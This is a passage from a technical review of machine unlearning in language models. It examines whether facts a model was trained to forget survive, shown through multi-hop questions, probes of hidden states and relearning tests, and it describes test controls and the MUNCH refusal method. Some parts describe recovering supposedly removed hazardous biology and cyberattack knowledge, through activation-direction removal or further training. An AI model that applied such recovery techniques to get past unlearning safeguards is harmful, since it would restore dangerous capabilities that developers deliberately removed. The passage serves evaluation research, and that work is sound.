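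A step may also matter only because it states the answer, as the last step of an explanation often does. Training against that sentence could make the model avoid the answer without affecting its reasoning. *FaithUn*, by Yang, Kim and colleagues, reports this side effect.

If the answer stays the same after a reasoning step is unlearned, the model may never have used the step, it may have another way to reach the answer, or the unlearning may not have removed the information. On average, unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted sentences by only 19% to 72%, depending on the model and the questions. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on how often the model actually relies on the reasoning it writes.

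The same design could test whether a task depends on a particular fact. Take the earlier example of a request for advice on Tesla's sale of batteries to SpaceX, where a good answer warns of a conflict of interest:

1. Check that the original model usually gives the warning.
2. Make one copy unlearn that Musk is Tesla's chief executive, and make several others unlearn equally well-known facts about other companies.
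3. Check that each copy has lost its own fact and little else.
4. Ask every copy for advice many times, and compare how often each gives the warning.

If the warning becomes much rarer only in the copy that lost the fact about Tesla, the warning depends on that fact. A developer could then give the same request to a model that was made to unlearn the fact with another method. If that model still gives the warning as often as the original, it is probably still using the fact.

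If every copy still gives the warning, the developer learns much less. The model may have another reason to warn about the sale, such as remembering news reports about earlier deals between the two companies. Or the unlearning may have only stopped the model from answering the direct question, in which case it has the same fault as the methods it was meant to test. No published study seems to have tried this design with a single fact and an open-ended task.

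## Why indirect routes survive inside the network

Researchers have found evidence for three explanations of how an unlearned model can still answer "Pretoria" when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. The model may hold a second copy of the removed fact in its later layers. It may link Tesla directly to Pretoria without using the fact. Or unlearning may have stopped the model from stating the fact while its earlier layers still retrieve it. More than one of these can be true of the same model.

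### Two steps in a single pass

The models in these experiments are transformers, which keep a separate internal representation, called a hidden state, for every token. Each layer updates the hidden states in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then adds information that its weights associate with the result. The layers run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. If the model doesn't write out its reasoning, it has to complete both steps of a two-step question in one pass through the layers, and an earlier layer can't use a later layer's result.

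Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Typically, the early layers turn the hidden state at "Imagine" into one that represents John Lennon. Attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where later layers retrieve Yoko Ono.

Researchers decode a hidden state to find out what it represents at a given layer. Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They ran the model on the question and copied one hidden state from one layer. Then they gave the same model a list of names with short descriptions, ending in a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one. If the model went on to name John Lennon, the copied state held enough information to identify him. A simpler method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly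 to a hidden state to see which token scores highest.

On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity could be decoded at the end of the first step in 46% of cases, and it first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average. The final answer could be decoded at the last word in 74% of cases, first around layer 13 or 14.

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses, so Biran and colleagues also blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the answer. At least one of three methods, this test and two decoding methods, detected relevant information passing to the last word in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. Because these figures combine all three methods, they don't show how often blocking alone changed the answer.

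They then tested questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of these questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This suggests that the model had often identified Lennon too late for the remaining layers to supply the fact about his wife. But a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of layers to try, and a question counted as repaired if any one pair worked, so some of the repairs may be due to luck.

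### A second copy in the later layers

A model can't look up a fact at layer 20 if the fact is stored only in layer 5. To answer "Who wrote *The Shining*?", the model can look up the author in an early layer. To answer "Who wrote the book about Jack Torrance?", it first has to identify the book, and by then it may have passed the layer that links the book to Stephen King. It would then need a second copy of that link in a later layer.

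In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) watched such copies form in a small eight-layer transformer. They invented 2,000 entities, gave each one 20 random facts, and trained the model on all these facts and on many two-step combinations of them. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the combinations, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

The model answered new two-step questions about 95% of the facts almost perfectly, but only after training for about 50 times as long as it took to learn the training data. It still could not answer two-step questions built from the other 5% after two million training steps, although it had learned each of those facts separately.

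To find out why, the researchers replaced individual hidden states with states from slightly different inputs and checked whether the answer changed. The layers up to the fifth looked up the first fact, and the last three looked up the second. Training had encouraged the model to store a fact in the upper layers only if that fact had appeared as a second step, so the model had two copies of some facts and one copy of others.

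If large models work this way, unlearning a fact with direct questions could remove the copy the model uses to answer those questions but leave the copy in later layers. Research on knowledge editing supports this. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) tested which feed-forward layers use the bridge entity to find the final answer. Intervening in layers 17 to 21 had a clear effect, whereas earlier research had traced direct answers mainly to shallower layers. *ACE* (2025) reports that editing deeper layers with multi-hop prompts improves multi-hop answers. It attributes the failures of existing editing methods to overlooking these layers and the neurons that activate them.

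These are interventions, so they are better evidence than decoding alone. But they concern overwriting facts, and a method that writes a new fact into a few chosen layers is more likely to miss a copy of the old one than gradient ascent, which can change every layer.

Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their unlearned models, whose accuracy had risen with every extra step in the question. They used Patchscopes to compare the direct question about *The Shining* with the two-step question about Jack Torrance. For the direct question, King's name became decodable in the middle layers. For the two-step question, the book's title appeared in layers 1 to 11 and King's name in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the route through the middle layers, which direct questions use most, and leaves the other route intact.

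Most of this analysis describes the model before unlearning. For the unlearned model, the paper reports only that it could hardly identify King from the direct question but still completed both steps of the indirect one.

The evidence is limited to a single pair of questions, which Shah and colleagues chose because unlearning had worked on one and failed on the other. Layers 12 to 32 include the middle layers, so the reported ranges don't establish that the two questions use different parts of the network. A name may also become decodable at a different layer from the one whose weights supplied it. Shah and colleagues call their account a candidate explanation and leave a quantitative analysis to others.

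### Shortcuts past the missing fact

A model may also have learned to connect the two ends of a chain directly. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, looked for such connections in 3,000 of MQuAKE's chains. In more than two-thirds of them, the first name and the final answer appeared together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appeared together 35,435 times, so a model hardly needs to identify the person who runs Twitter to guess their citizenship.

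When two names appear together, a shortcut between them is possible, but that doesn't prove the model uses one. Ju and colleagues therefore checked how many of the neurons that mattered for the separate facts also mattered for the multi-hop question. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.4% when the two names had appeared together at most ten times and 2.9% when they had appeared together more often. The overlap was slightly lower in the second case, as expected if the model used shortcuts, but it was very low in both.

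Their editing results are more persuasive. They blame shortcuts for about 20% of the failures on multi-hop questions after an edit, and such failures became significantly rarer when they erased the neurons most responsible for the shortcuts. But by their count most failures had other causes, and nobody has measured the share due to shortcuts in unlearning.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested how well models combine facts when no shortcut is available. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting name and answer never appeared in the same document. They also discarded any question that a model could still answer with the name removed. They then counted how often each of 41 models, when it knew both facts, answered correctly without writing the bridge entity.

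The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The table shows the two best models of the time.

| Model | Bridge is a country, % correct | Bridge is a year, % correct | All questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the 7,232 questions use a year as the bridge. Only 166 use a country, so the high scores come from a much smaller sample. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly.

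Models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions against shortcuts. In an older dataset about celebrities, 85% of the questions were open to shortcuts, including 88% of those about the currency of a celebrity's country.

In FaithUn, unlearning Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship hardly changed the probability of "United States dollar" as her country's currency. The model may have associated her directly with the dollar, or favoured a common answer. But it may equally have gone on using her citizenship, because models are best at combining two facts without shortcuts when a country links them.

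Questions that use a year as the bridge have the opposite problem. A model that can rarely combine someone's birth year with another fact before unlearning will rarely do so afterwards, even if it still knows the year.

### Facts that the model retrieves but doesn't state

Unlearning can suppress a fact by adding something that counteracts it, without removing the fact. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this in models that had unlearned celebrity facts from FaithUn. They scored each neuron's influence on the right answer much as KLUE does.

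If unlearning erases a fact, the neurons that promote the right answer should have less influence, whereas if it hides the fact, other neurons should start to suppress that answer. For most unlearning methods, suppression increased more than promotion fell. With gradient ascent plus retain training, promotion fell only in the last layers.

These scores measure the influence of neurons but do not show where the fact is stored, so Yang and colleagues also retrained the models. They took the facts that each unlearned model got wrong, retrained it on a tenth of them and tested it on the rest. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Llama-3.2 3B recovered 68.4% of the facts left out of retraining. After unlearning with SSIUU, their own method, which penalises growing opposition during unlearning, it recovered only 14.8%.

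Because FaithUn's questions have three options, a model that had lost every fact could still get a third of them right once retraining had changed its guesses. Recovery rates for gradient ascent with retain training (48.1%), RMU (52.6%) and KLUE (57.1%) are above that level, while NPO's (18.3%) is below it. The numbers of facts were also small, so a rate of 68.4% could be 13 facts out of 19, and the researchers reported the highest score reached during retraining.

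In another test, the models were trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. No method on Llama then recovered more than a third, so we can infer little about hidden knowledge from this result. On Qwen-2.5 3B, however, gradient ascent recovered 63.6%.

A logit-lens test also suggests that Llama kept the facts after gradient ascent with retain training. In the hidden states of layers 18 to 27, the right answer ranked above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. If the facts were gone, this would be expected half the time. To rank the right answer lower this consistently, the model must still distinguish it from the wrong ones.

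Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to read removed answers from the hidden states of an unlearned model. They attached a probe, a new output layer, to each of the model's layers in turn. They trained the probe on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and tested it on the other 20%.

In one example, a model trained with NPO to unlearn BBC articles gave 2004 as the year of Elton John's stag party. A probe three layers before the last gave the correct year, 2005. Probes exposed similar leaks at several layers on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, even when the models' own answers revealed little. RMU did well on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, but its hidden states leaked more than NPO's when the probe could write free text.

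They also proved that hiding information in this way is possible. The output layer multiplies the last hidden state $R$ by a matrix $W$ to give every token a score, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises all the scores equally, the output can't reveal what $R$ encodes along $v$. Let $S$ be the meaning of the removed answer, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text before it. Under some assumptions about the noise in $R$,

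$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right).$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\varepsilon$ is how far the changes in the scores are from being equal, and $\mu_S$ is how far the answer moves $R$ along $v$ on average. $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. When $\varepsilon=0$, the output reveals nothing about the answer, however much information about it the hidden state contains.

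The theorem doesn't show that unlearning produces this situation. It also concerns the last hidden state, after which no layers remain that could use the fact as a step towards something else. Leaks in earlier layers matter more for indirect use.

The probe results aren't compared with results from a model trained from scratch without the forget set. A probe trained on 80% of the questions may learn enough about an invented author to predict some of the remaining answers, even on a model that was never trained on text about that author. The paper's retraining test lacks the same comparison. NPO cut the overlap between the model's text and the removed articles from 56.3 to 0.3, and training on a small part of the forget set raised it back to 41.5. A model never trained on the articles would also have learned something from this training.

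PARS trains a model so that probes find less in its hidden states. After retraining, the overlap with the removed articles was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist retraining. This is a 35% reduction, although the summary of the paper that proposes PARS gives 61%. The improvement suggests that information in the hidden states helps a model relearn, but not that the model uses it to answer indirect questions.

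Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers rather than language models. They made models unlearn one of ten image classes and compared each with ten reference models retrained without that class. On images of the removed class, the hidden states of another retrained model had an average similarity of 0.800 to the references, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model unlearned with SCRUB no longer recognised any images of the class, but its average similarity to the references was 0.517.

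A low similarity doesn't mean that the model still holds the removed information. The original model, which recognised 98.65% of these images, scored 0.580, higher than SCRUB. A method called Amnesiac scored only 0.087, but its models never relearned the class within the time allowed when the researchers retrained them on five images. This retraining is the better test:

| Model | Successful runs | Rounds needed to relearn the class | Accuracy on other classes afterwards, % |
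|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | |

Models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D relearned the class faster than models that had never seen it, and they still recognised most other images, which is good evidence that some knowledge of the class had survived. The SCRUB model also relearned the class quickly, but this isn't good evidence because it no longer recognised any other class. The experiment shows how to test for hidden knowledge, but it used classifiers that name one object in a picture, so it can't show whether a language model would use a removed fact as a step in its reasoning.

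### How the wording of the training text matters

The way a model first learned a fact may affect how easily a developer can remove it. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned the same facts from different texts. Unlearning worked better when the training data described each fact in several ways rather than one. It was also easier when the facts to remove and the facts to keep were in separate passages.

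The result for paraphrases is surprising, since repeating a fact in different words might be expected to make it harder to remove. Perhaps several descriptions teach the model one general association, which unlearning can weaken, while a single description ties the fact to a particular sentence. The result for separate passages is easier to understand. If one paragraph mentions Tesla, Musk and Pretoria together, the model may learn all the connections between them, including the shortcut from Tesla to Pretoria.

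The facts stayed the same and only the text changed, so the change in text caused these differences. Developers can use this when adding new facts to a model, for instance by keeping each customer's data in its own passages. It helps little with facts about Tesla, which the model has already learned from a vast number of texts that nobody arranged with unlearning in mind.

### Telling the explanations apart

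The position of the removed fact in the question is a first clue to why indirect routes survive. The table shows what we would expect if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | Removed fact comes first: "Where was Tesla's chief executive born?" | Removed fact comes last: "Who wrote the book about Jack Torrance?" |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy in later layers | Answer disappears | Answer survives |
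| Shortcut | Answer survives | Answer survives |
| Suppression of the removed name | Answer survives | Answer disappears |

A second copy of a fact in the later layers doesn't help when the model needs that fact at the start. The removed fact always comes first in FaithUn, so its leaks point to shortcuts or suppression. Suppressing Musk's name needn't stop the model from answering "Pretoria", but suppressing King's name should block it as an answer to any question. The question about Jack Torrance, whose answer is King, therefore points to a second copy or a shortcut. These distinctions are less clear in real models, since unlearning may suppress a name more strongly after some questions than after others.

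Only interventions could establish why indirect routes survive, and using invented people and companies would make those interventions possible. Researchers could measure shortcuts by counting the multi-hop questions that a reference model retrained without the facts still answers.

Researchers could test for a second copy by training a model to forget only the answers to questions in which the removed fact comes last, changing only the later layers. If the model then failed those questions but still answered the direct question, the two kinds of question probably relied on different copies. If it failed both, the copies might be shared, or the training might have suppressed the name altogether.

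To test for suppression, researchers could copy the hidden state at the company's name from an early layer of the unlearned model into the original model, then have the original model finish processing the direct question. If it named the chief executive, the unlearned model's early layers might still be retrieving the fact. But the original model could also identify the company from the copied state and retrieve the chief executive's name itself. Repeating the test with a hidden state from the retrained model would show how often this happens. Only a higher success rate with the unlearned model's state would be evidence that the fact had survived in that model's early layers.

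## What an indirect test shows, and how far direct tests understate

The experiments with multi-hop questions used different models, facts and scores, so the raw results don't show how much a direct test misses. Dividing a model's accuracy after unlearning by its accuracy before makes them easier to compare:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

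This is 1 minus the forget quality that Qian and colleagues report. If models that lost a fact also lost every answer that depends on it, they would keep at most the same share of their multi-hop answers as of their direct answers.

### The earlier results on one scale

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B unlearn 250 well-known people, places, organisations and works. They then asked it 11,906 direct questions and 3,398 two-step ones, which all start from something the model was meant to forget. A two-step question might ask which county Taylor Swift's birthplace is in.

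| Experiment | Model | Method | Direct answers kept, % | Multi-hop answers kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Phi-3.5-Mini | NPO with retain training | 41 | 109 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | NPO with retain training | 67 | 92 |
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of twelve | 20 | 28 (two hops), 40 (three hops) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of four | 64 | 79 |
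| Qian and colleagues, chains only | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six | 58 | 61 |
| Qian and colleagues, chains only | Qwen3-14B | Average of six | 54 | 59 |
| Qian and colleagues, chains only | Qwen3-32B | Average of six | 54 | 53 |

Models kept a larger share of their multi-hop answers than of their direct ones in six of the seven rows, but the size of the gap varies widely. A developer who tested Phi only with direct questions would conclude that it had lost 59% of its answers, although it had lost none of the multi-hop ones. Qwen3-32B lost about the same share of both.

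Averaging the rows would make little sense, partly because the researchers scored answers differently. Choi and colleagues counted how often the right answer was the model's top prediction. On their other measure, ROUGE-L, Phi kept 49% of its direct score and 51% of its multi-hop score, so the largest gap in the table almost disappears. But ROUGE-L can give a correct answer a low score, which is why Qian and colleagues used a language model as the judge. In their example, the reference answer to a question about what Azkaban, the prison in the Harry Potter books, is for is "magical criminals". A model that answers "Wizards and witches who have committed crimes" scores about 0.12 on ROUGE-L.

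The share kept also reflects any general improvement or damage to the model. One way to correct for this is to divide it by the share kept on retained questions of the same kind. Phi kept 84% of its direct answers and 111% of its multi-hop answers on retained facts, so its corrected figures for removed facts are 49% for direct questions and 98% for multi-hop ones. Llama's are 71% and 95%. The correction lowers Phi's odd multi-hop figure of 109% to 98%, but the gap between direct and multi-hop questions is still large.

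Liu and colleagues' model kept 83% of its direct answers about people and things it was meant to remember, and 79% of its answers to two-step questions about those it was meant to forget. These figures are close, so general damage to the model could explain most of the loss on two-step questions. With gradient ascent, the model kept more of its two-step answers about removed subjects (81%) than of its direct answers about retained ones (77%). The proper comparison would use two-step questions about retained subjects, which their test doesn't include.

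Replacing the name with a photograph produced a larger gap. After unlearning from text alone, the model kept 64% of its direct answers when the question gave the name, but 89% when it showed a picture. With pictures, the model kept 86% of its answers about subjects it was meant to retain, so unlearning had no visible effect specific to the removed facts. Unlearning can fail even on a question about a single fact if the question identifies the subject in another way.

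### What two facts should add up to

If Shah and colleagues' models had answered two-hop questions, such as the one about Jack Torrance, by joining two independently remembered facts, their accuracy should have been the product of the 20.1% they scored on removed facts and the 61.7% they scored on neighbouring ones:

$$0.201 \times 0.617 \approx 0.124.$$

They actually answered 27.0%. For each of the twelve methods, actual accuracy was between 1.6 and 3.8 times what the same calculation predicts. For Phi-4-mini, Granite and TOFU's invented authors, it predicts 12% to 14%, but the models scored 27% to 30%.

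Independence is a doubtful assumption, because training that damages one fact about a book probably damages others about the same book. But dropping it doesn't rescue the prediction. At best, the model would know the neighbouring fact in every case where it still gave the removed one:

$$P(\text{both facts}) \le \min(0.201,\ 0.617) = 0.201.$$

Actual accuracy is above even this limit, so at least one other assumption must be wrong.

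The main worry is that the direct question underestimates what the model retains. If unlearning suppressed King's name only in answers to direct questions, or left a second copy of the fact in later layers, the fact would survive in more than 20.1% of cases.

There are less worrying explanations. The model may link Torrance directly to King, without needing both facts. Some multi-hop questions may also have easier answers. "Stephen King" is a reasonable guess for the author of almost any horror novel, and some questions ask for a name the training never targeted, such as his wife's. Shah and colleagues sampled each kind of question separately, so the two-hop questions may happen to involve better-known books, whose authors are harder to forget. Chance alone could produce a difference of 7 points between samples of about a hundred questions, but it is unlikely to have done so on three models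 and two sets of people.

The prediction is too high in assuming that a model with both facts always combines them, because models often fail to. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the one between 12% and 27%.

### Controls that a sound test needs

A right answer is evidence of a surviving fact only if a model without the fact would probably have got the question wrong. Suppose a model that holds the fact answers a multi-hop question correctly 60% of the time, and a model that never learned it does so 30% of the time through shortcuts and guesses. A right answer then only doubles the odds that the fact survived. For a direct question about the birthplace of an invented author, the two rates might be 95% and 1%, and a right answer would multiply the odds by 95.

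Measuring the lower rate requires a reference model retrained without the forget set. According to Yoon and colleagues, TOFU and MUSE provide one and RWKU does not. MUSE uses its reference only in its privacy test and otherwise treats a lower ROUGE-L score on the forget set as better, and several later papers use TOFU without its reference. If the reference answers 15% of the multi-hop questions and the unlearned model answers 27%, the leak is 12 points. If the unlearned model answers only 5%, it has probably learned to avoid those answers. The reference could also deduce some removed facts, like those Wei and colleagues studied, from retained ones, so it helps to distinguish the facts a model deduces from those it still stores.

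Nobody will retrain a large model just to test facts about Tesla. A tester could instead use an older model whose training data ended before the fact became true. Older models are usually weaker, so the substitute is imperfect, but it would give some idea of how well a model can do with shortcuts and guesses.

Guessing needs its own control because answers differ so much in how easy they are to guess. Suppose a model that has lost a sports club's country always says "Europe" when asked for the continent, and that this is right half the time. If it scored 90% before unlearning, complete forgetting still leaves it with 50%, so it appears to have kept 56% of its answers. The same forgetting would leave a score near zero if the answers were personal names. Where the tester can estimate the guessing rate $g$, a fairer measure is

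$$\frac{\text{accuracy after} - g}{\text{accuracy before} - g},$$

which gives zero in both cases. Yang and colleagues, whose test of 41 models was designed to exclude shortcuts, avoided the problem by leaving out answers with few possible values, such as blood types.

The tester should also use only questions that the original model could answer. Liu and colleagues' original model got 30% of the two-step questions wrong. If those questions stay in the test, any that the unlearned model gets right count as knowledge it kept, even though the original model hadn't shown that knowledge. Some of the original model's right answers were lucky, though, and losing them can look like forgetting. Running the original model again on the selected questions shows how many right answers don't recur.

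A tester also needs to ask directly about each of the other links in the chain. If unlearning has also made the model forget that Musk was born in Pretoria, the model will fail to name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive even if it still knows who he is, and the tester would be wrong to count that failure as successful forgetting. The fall to 61.7% on neighbouring facts suggests that such cases are common. A tester who keeps only the chains whose other links survive doesn't need a calculation like the one above.

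The tester can check for shortcuts by removing the words that lead to the bridge entity, so that "The birthplace of Tesla's chief executive is" becomes "The birthplace of Tesla is". If the model still continues with "Pretoria", it may be associating the company with the city. The tester can also remove the company, leaving "The birthplace of the chief executive is". If the model still answers "Pretoria", it is responding to the kind of question rather than to Tesla.

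Some shortcuts are easier to prevent than to detect. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer correctly by naming her home country, because she was born in 1984, when the United States hosted them. Yang and colleagues excluded questions with such coincidences. They also excluded questions that go from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, because texts about the novel usually name its author. They would probably have excluded the question about Jack Torrance too, because it connects the same three things in a different order.

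Finally, a model can score low because it no longer writes coherent text. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained with gradient ascent kept repeating the word "always" and scored close to zero, as if it had forgotten perfectly. Multiple-choice tests can hide this problem. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* points out that a wrong choice may mean the model lost the knowledge, now ranks the options differently, or can no longer write coherent text. Reading some of the model's free-text answers, and asking it questions in the same format about facts it was meant to keep, would help distinguish these cases.

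### Direct and indirect tests often rank methods alike

A developer who only has to choose an unlearning method may not need indirect questions. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, ranking the twelve methods by direct accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by two-hop accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.96) or three-hop accuracy (0.97). On TOFU, their combined score for one, two and three hops also agrees fairly well with the benchmark's own measure of forgetting (a correlation of 0.79 in absolute value). This agreement is more informative because TOFU's measure compares each model with a retrained reference.

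Liu and colleagues tried each of their four methods in two ways, changing either all the weights or a small added set. These eight versions rank the same on direct and two-step questions, except that the last two swap places. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between chain questions and direct questions was between 0.83 and 0.94 on the three models, although with only six methods a few swaps in rank can change the correlation a lot.

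The agreement doesn't extend to every form of question. On Llama, ranking the six methods by elimination questions almost reverses the order given by direct questions, with a correlation of −0.71. Damage to the models' reasoning may explain some of this, so it isn't clear that the elimination questions give the better ranking.

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, suspected that a single accuracy figure hides surviving knowledge. They made models unlearn how to carry out cyberattacks and tested them on about 34,000 questions from 13 areas, such as reconnaissance and gaining initial access. They then borrowed a technique from education research, which estimates a student's mastery of each concept from the questions the student gets right. In their main version, the predicted chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

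$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(f\bigl((\theta_i - \beta_j)\odot q_j\bigr)\bigr),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's mastery of each concept, $\beta_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $q_j$ picks out the concepts that the question tests. The functions $f$ and $\sigma$ turn the difference between mastery and difficulty into a probability.

Average mastery correlated with plain accuracy at 0.93, but this is weaker support for simple tests than it looks, because both figures come from the same answers and were bound to agree. A more informative result is that mastery stayed about the same when Lang and colleagues used only their harder questions, which describe a scenario and combine about two attack techniques each. If the easier questions had missed much of what the models could apply, the two mastery estimates should have differed more.

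Lang and colleagues still advise against relying on the average. NPO with retain training cut Llama's accuracy from 62% to 50% but hardly changed its mastery of reconnaissance. Their example of gradient ascent with retain training is less convincing. Llama seemed to retain some skill at collecting data from a compromised system, but its overall accuracy was 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was no longer answering normally, so its apparent skills are hard to interpret.

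### Tests that find too much

Researchers can also overestimate what a model has kept. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One technique was to compare the hidden states of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text, then remove the direction in which they differ. On the version unlearned with RMU, this raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28% to 54%. The original model scored 73%.

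The researcher then had the model write out its reasoning on questions where its answer had changed. Only 40% of these texts supported the right answer. In another 23%, the model picked the right option but the text did not support it, and in the remaining 37% the text contradicted the choice or made no sense. For a variant of RMU, the share with sound reasoning was 47%.

Part of the problem came from damage to the models rather than from the recovery. Even on questions the two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the texts contained sound reasoning. Of the 26 points the RMU model regained, roughly 10 are genuine if we count only answers with sound reasoning, and roughly 16 if we allow for how poorly this model generally explains its correct answers. The samples were small, so these figures are rough.

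The same experiment shows why a recovery test needs questions on other subjects. After further training on school mathematics, a model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain training improved from 26% to 54% in biology. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, also rose, from 25% to 55%. The extra training seems to have repaired its ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general.

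Unlike these attempts to undo unlearning, indirect questions don't change the model. But FaithUn and other indirect tests also score only the option a model picks, so some of the leaks they report may be no more genuine than the recovered answers.

### What direct tests are still good for

Direct questions are the best way to show that unlearning has failed. If a model still names Tesla's chief executive on request after being made to unlearn who he is, a shortcut or a lucky guess is unlikely, and the developer can skip the indirect test until there is a better unlearning method. Direct questions also take little enough compute to compare many methods and settings, and the rankings suggest that whichever does best will usually do well on chains too.

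Direct tests are also needed to interpret indirect results, since a multi-hop leak is less surprising in a model that still states many of the removed facts when asked directly. A direct question involves a single fact, so a drop in accuracy on it is easier to trace to that fact than a drop on a multi-hop question, where any step may have failed.

A developer can't infer from a low direct score how many indirect answers remain, though. Applying a fixed correction wouldn't help, because the share of multi-hop answers that models kept ranged from about the same as the share of direct answers to 2.6 times as much. A developer who has promised that a fact is no longer usable therefore has to test whether the model can still use it.

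## Methods that try to remove indirect uses, and their cost

A developer who finds in testing that a model still uses an unlearned fact indirectly can either intercept the questions that depend on that fact or change the model further. Interception leaves the fact in the weights. Further changes can prevent more of the indirect uses, but they usually damage other knowledge too.

### MUNCH: refusing when one step looks uncertain

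Choi and colleagues proposed a remedy, called MUNCH, for the leaks they found through multi-hop questions. Unlearning works better on direct questions, so MUNCH turns a multi-hop question back into direct ones. Asked for the occupation of Sydney's head of government, it goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the question into "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
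2. The original model, saved from before unlearning, answers these sub-questions in order.
3. The unlearned model computes how likely it finds each answer.
4. If any answer is too unlikely, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise it returns the last answer.

If $a_i$ is the answer to sub-question $q_i$, $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities in the unlearned model and $\tau$ is a threshold, the system refuses when

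$$\max_i\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid q_i)\bigr] > \tau.$$

This works on Llama even though the model still ranked the right answer first for two-thirds of the removed facts. The right answers to removed facts had become much less likely on average. After NPO with retain training, the loss on direct questions, which rises as the right answer becomes less likely, went from 0.6 to 8.8 for removed facts and only to 2.9 for retained ones.

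The table shows how often the right answer to a multi-hop question ranked first, without and with MUNCH, after Choi and colleagues removed 523 facts. All the methods include retain training.

| Model and method | Removed facts, % | Retained facts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 88.3 → 6.8 | 93.0 → 80.5 |
| Llama, DPO | 90.3 → 6.7 | 95.4 → 80.8 |
| Llama, NPO | 90.0 → 7.4 | 95.4 → 86.2 |
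| Phi, gradient ascent | 80.9 → 10.1 | 85.3 → 73.2 |
| Phi, DPO | 91.1 → 11.0 | 95.1 → 82.1 |
| Phi, NPO | 88.5 → 10.8 | 90.2 → 76.8 |

MUNCH blocked most of the leaks but lowered scores by 9 to 15 points on questions the model should still answer. Some of the refusals on those questions may have nothing to do with removed facts. For example, the original Llama placed the rugby club Castres Olympique in the United Kingdom. If it repeats this error when answering a sub-question, the unlearned model will assign the answer a low probability simply because it is wrong.

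The unlearned model may also contribute less than the design suggests, because MUNCH first compares each sub-question with a stored list of the removed facts and skips the uncertainty check when it finds a close match. The main scores don't show how much each mechanism contributes. Choi and colleagues also adapted MeLLo, a knowledge-editing system, to refuse whenever an intermediate answer matches a fact on such a list. This version used no unlearned model, and it cut accuracy on Llama's removed facts to 17.5% and kept 84.8% on retained ones.

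MUNCH needs no training, but the test suits it well because MQuAKE's questions are built from chains of triples, and splitting them produces something close to the direct questions used for unlearning. Choi and colleagues also chose the threshold by comparing the forget set with retained validation questions, so the scores on removed facts don't come from a fresh sample. A harder case would be a request for advice on a business deal where it matters who Tesla's chief executive is, but the question doesn't divide neatly.

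Choi and colleagues acknowledge that MUNCH doesn't erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights. The developer must also keep running the original model, which still contains everything people asked to have removed.

### Removing the supporting facts as well

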